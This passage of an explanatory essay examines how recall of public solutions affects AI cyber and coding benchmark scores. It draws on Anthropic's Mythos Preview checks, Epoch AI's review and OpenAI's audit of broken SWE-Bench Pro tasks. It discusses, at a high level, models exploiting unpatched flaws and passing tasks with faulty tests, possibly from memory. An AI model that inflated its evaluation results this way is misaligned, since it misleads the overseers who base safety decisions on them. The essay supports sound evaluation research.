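Models A and B from the earlier example, which both score 66%, show how much this can matter. Model A passes 90% of the tasks with public solutions and 50% of the rest, while Model B passes 66% of both kinds. Suppose a share q of the tasks in use have public solutions, and Model A's memory is as helpful there as in the test. Its pass rate in use is then

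0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

If 80% of the tasks in use have public solutions, Model A passes 82% of them and is the more capable model. If only 10% do, Model A passes 54% and Model B is more capable. Model A's test score matches its pass rate in use only if 40% of the tasks in use have public solutions, as in the test.

### Published knowledge can be enough to do harm

An attacker doesn't need a new technique if the target's owner hasn't installed the fix for a published software flaw. A model that can retrieve and apply published knowledge could therefore do damage.

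Anthropic came to a similar view after entering Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions in 2025. Claude trailed the best human teams on the hardest challenges, but the company concluded that automating attacks on basic weaknesses could already favour attackers, who need to succeed only once. In a contest between technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. Such an agent would achieve little against a well-defended system, but it could quickly try simple attacks on many systems.

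Some safety policies treat known and new dangers separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges that the model has reached the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not the higher one. An evaluator who discounted everything the model had learned from published sources could miss the danger that it would help someone make a known weapon.

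Anyone can look up published knowledge, so how much a model adds by remembering it depends on how much skill it takes to use. In the cipher experiments described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right attack but couldn't write working code for it. A model that can also carry out the attack spares its user from learning how. The risk argument therefore applies to remembered attacks that the model can execute, but it gives no reason to count remembered flags.

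Whether evaluators should let an agent search the web depends on what they are testing. An attacker would allow it, so a test of the risk from attackers should too. But web access would spoil a test of whether the agent can solve a new challenge unaided.

### Forecasts and comparisons between models

The case against counting recall is that a developer may want to predict how a model would do against software that nobody has examined yet, and a score raised by recall will make that forecast too high. In the CTFusion study, for example, the success rate on archived challenges was more than twice the rate in live competitions, although differences in difficulty may explain much of that gap.

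Recall also distorts comparisons between models. A newer model usually has a later training cutoff, so it may have seen more solutions than its predecessor and can score higher without being more skilled. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason. According to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

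The two arguments conflict only if a single score has to estimate the danger to both unpatched systems and new targets. Leaving out recalled attacks would make the estimate too low for unpatched systems, while including them would make it too high for new targets.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, assessed the two abilities separately. Exploiting a known flaw is close to the second claim about scores, and finding an unknown one is close to the third.

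For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Many of these benchmarks use flaws that were already public. CyberGym contains 1,507 historical flaws, and SCONE-Bench contains 405 smart contracts (programs that handle cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, so remembering the description doesn't help, but the model might still remember a published attack. Epoch adjusted some scores because certain tasks were impossible. The index still doesn't separate recall from skill, so it is better evidence about known flaws than about new ones.

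Even for known flaws, a benchmark may be easier than a real attack. ExploitGym, for example, switches off standard security protections. But Mythos Preview also made a large gain on ExploitBench, which leaves them on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

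Finding unknown flaws is better evidence of ability on new tasks, because a model can't remember a flaw that nobody has reported. Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark with room left for improvement, so it counted the flaws recorded at 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview. In April the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above that level.

This increase doesn't prove that the model was much better at finding flaws, because spending also rose. Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that the model's advantage probably lies more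 in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same budget to search the same unexamined code.

Epoch concludes that if models like this became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities is enough to support this conclusion.

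Recall is only one reason people disagree about such models. A May 2026 analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, put Mythos Preview close to the trend on hacking, or ahead by a few weeks. Epoch AI notes that some comparisons used an early version of the model, and that the strongest models were already near the maximum score on several older benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the May analysis estimated a lead of about three months over the trend, but listed memorisation as a possible cause.

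### How developers check for recall

Anthropic had tested that possibility with the patch comparison described earlier, in which a Claude model estimated the probability of memorisation. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked memorised, Anthropic removed the task for all of them. It then recalculated the scores at every possible threshold for that probability.

Filtering at the reference threshold removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. This reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. Before filtering, the lead was 24.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, and the smallest of the three leads was 9.5 points, so at least six points remained on every version.

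Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. Its check provides good evidence about recall that shows up in the patch, but an agent that remembers the idea behind a fix and writes its own code would pass. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks. The check is therefore more useful for comparing the models than for correcting either model's score.

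A simpler check measures how much the agent's patch overlaps with the gold patch. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, divided the number of added lines the two patches shared by the number of distinct lines in the two combined. On refactoring tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. They interpret this as sharing between a third and half of the lines, but the shared proportion of each patch is probably larger. For example, two 100-line patches with 68 lines in common would score 68 ÷ 132, or about 0.51. An average can also hide a few copied patches. On the other hand, many of these tasks prescribe part of the design, so even independent solutions would overlap. The researchers acknowledge that their check can't rule out memorisation.

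Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in its training data. It then changed 100 questions so that the old answers would be wrong. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the new versions, which suggests that memorised answers had contributed little. The new versions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorisation.

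New tasks avoid the problem of memorised answers. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff, and the model scored 97.6%, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three judges were Claude models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

Live competitions also let Anthropic be confident that Claude hasn't seen the answers, although the challenges may reuse familiar designs. In 2025, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges at picoCTF, which is aimed at secondary-school pupils, and finished in the top 3% of teams. It solved none at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest events, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. These results come from models that are now well out of date.

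Developers don't check for memorisation consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues cite the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic left suspect tasks out of its main SWE-bench scores. The SWE-bench section of the September 2026 system card reports that Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on the Pro version, but mentions no check for memorisation.

Anthropic discloses more about other tests in the same document. It warns that Mythos 5.1, whose training cutoff is June 2026, may have been trained on some of the June 2026 papers behind ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. For Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had a model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the agent had retrieved it from such a source. Anthropic also used DeepSWE, which has 113 programming tasks written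 from scratch. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on it, although some of the hidden tests rejected valid solutions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Faulty tests can mislead a developer even when no model has memorised the solutions. OpenAI uses evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe to release. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

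The warning accompanied an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI first used an automated filter to read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and this flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed:

- AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
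- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The figure could be too low, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed.

Some tasks had the same faults as tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and others had misleading instructions. Both problems make a capable model fail. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

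Some models appear to have passed tasks they should have found very hard. By the agents' count, 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tasks whose tests checked too little make up only 4.1%. That leaves at least 3.6%, or about 26 tasks, that the model passed despite unfair tests or poor instructions. The engineers' count gives about 37. The model may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, but it may also have remembered them.

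These errors can affect a safety decision in opposite directions. Tests that reject correct work could hide a real danger if a developer argues that a model is safe because it scores poorly. If a high score triggers restrictions, a model could be restricted because it remembered solutions, even though it can't handle new targets.

### What a report should disclose

A report can state which of the three claims a score is meant to support and give the information readers need to judge that claim.

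| Claim | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| The model can do these tasks | The tools, budget and number of attempts; how many tasks were faulty; how many passes came from lookup or exposed answers |
| It can do similar tasks in use | Whether the agent could search the web; which security protections were on; how many passes involved carrying out the method; separate scores for tasks with and without public solutions |
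| It can do new tasks | The training cutoff and the date of each task; scores on tasks published after the cutoff; how their difficulty compares with that of the older tasks; any remaining overlap with training data |

Trajectory audits can supply some of this information, such as whether an agent carried out an attack or copied a flag. Dates need to be exact to be useful. For ArXivMath, readers can't tell from a cutoff of "June 2026" which of that month's papers the model could have seen.

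Developers who check for memorisation should report their method, the number of tasks they removed and the scores before and after removal. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives all of these for SWE-bench. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a developer found no memorisation or didn't look for it.

Separate scores matter most for the second claim, because a developer can't know every system people will use a model on. For Model A, the report would give 90% for tasks with public solutions and 50% for the rest, alongside the overall 66%. A hospital with many old, unpatched computers could then give more weight to the 90%, and a company worried about attacks on its own unpublished software could give more weight to the 50%.
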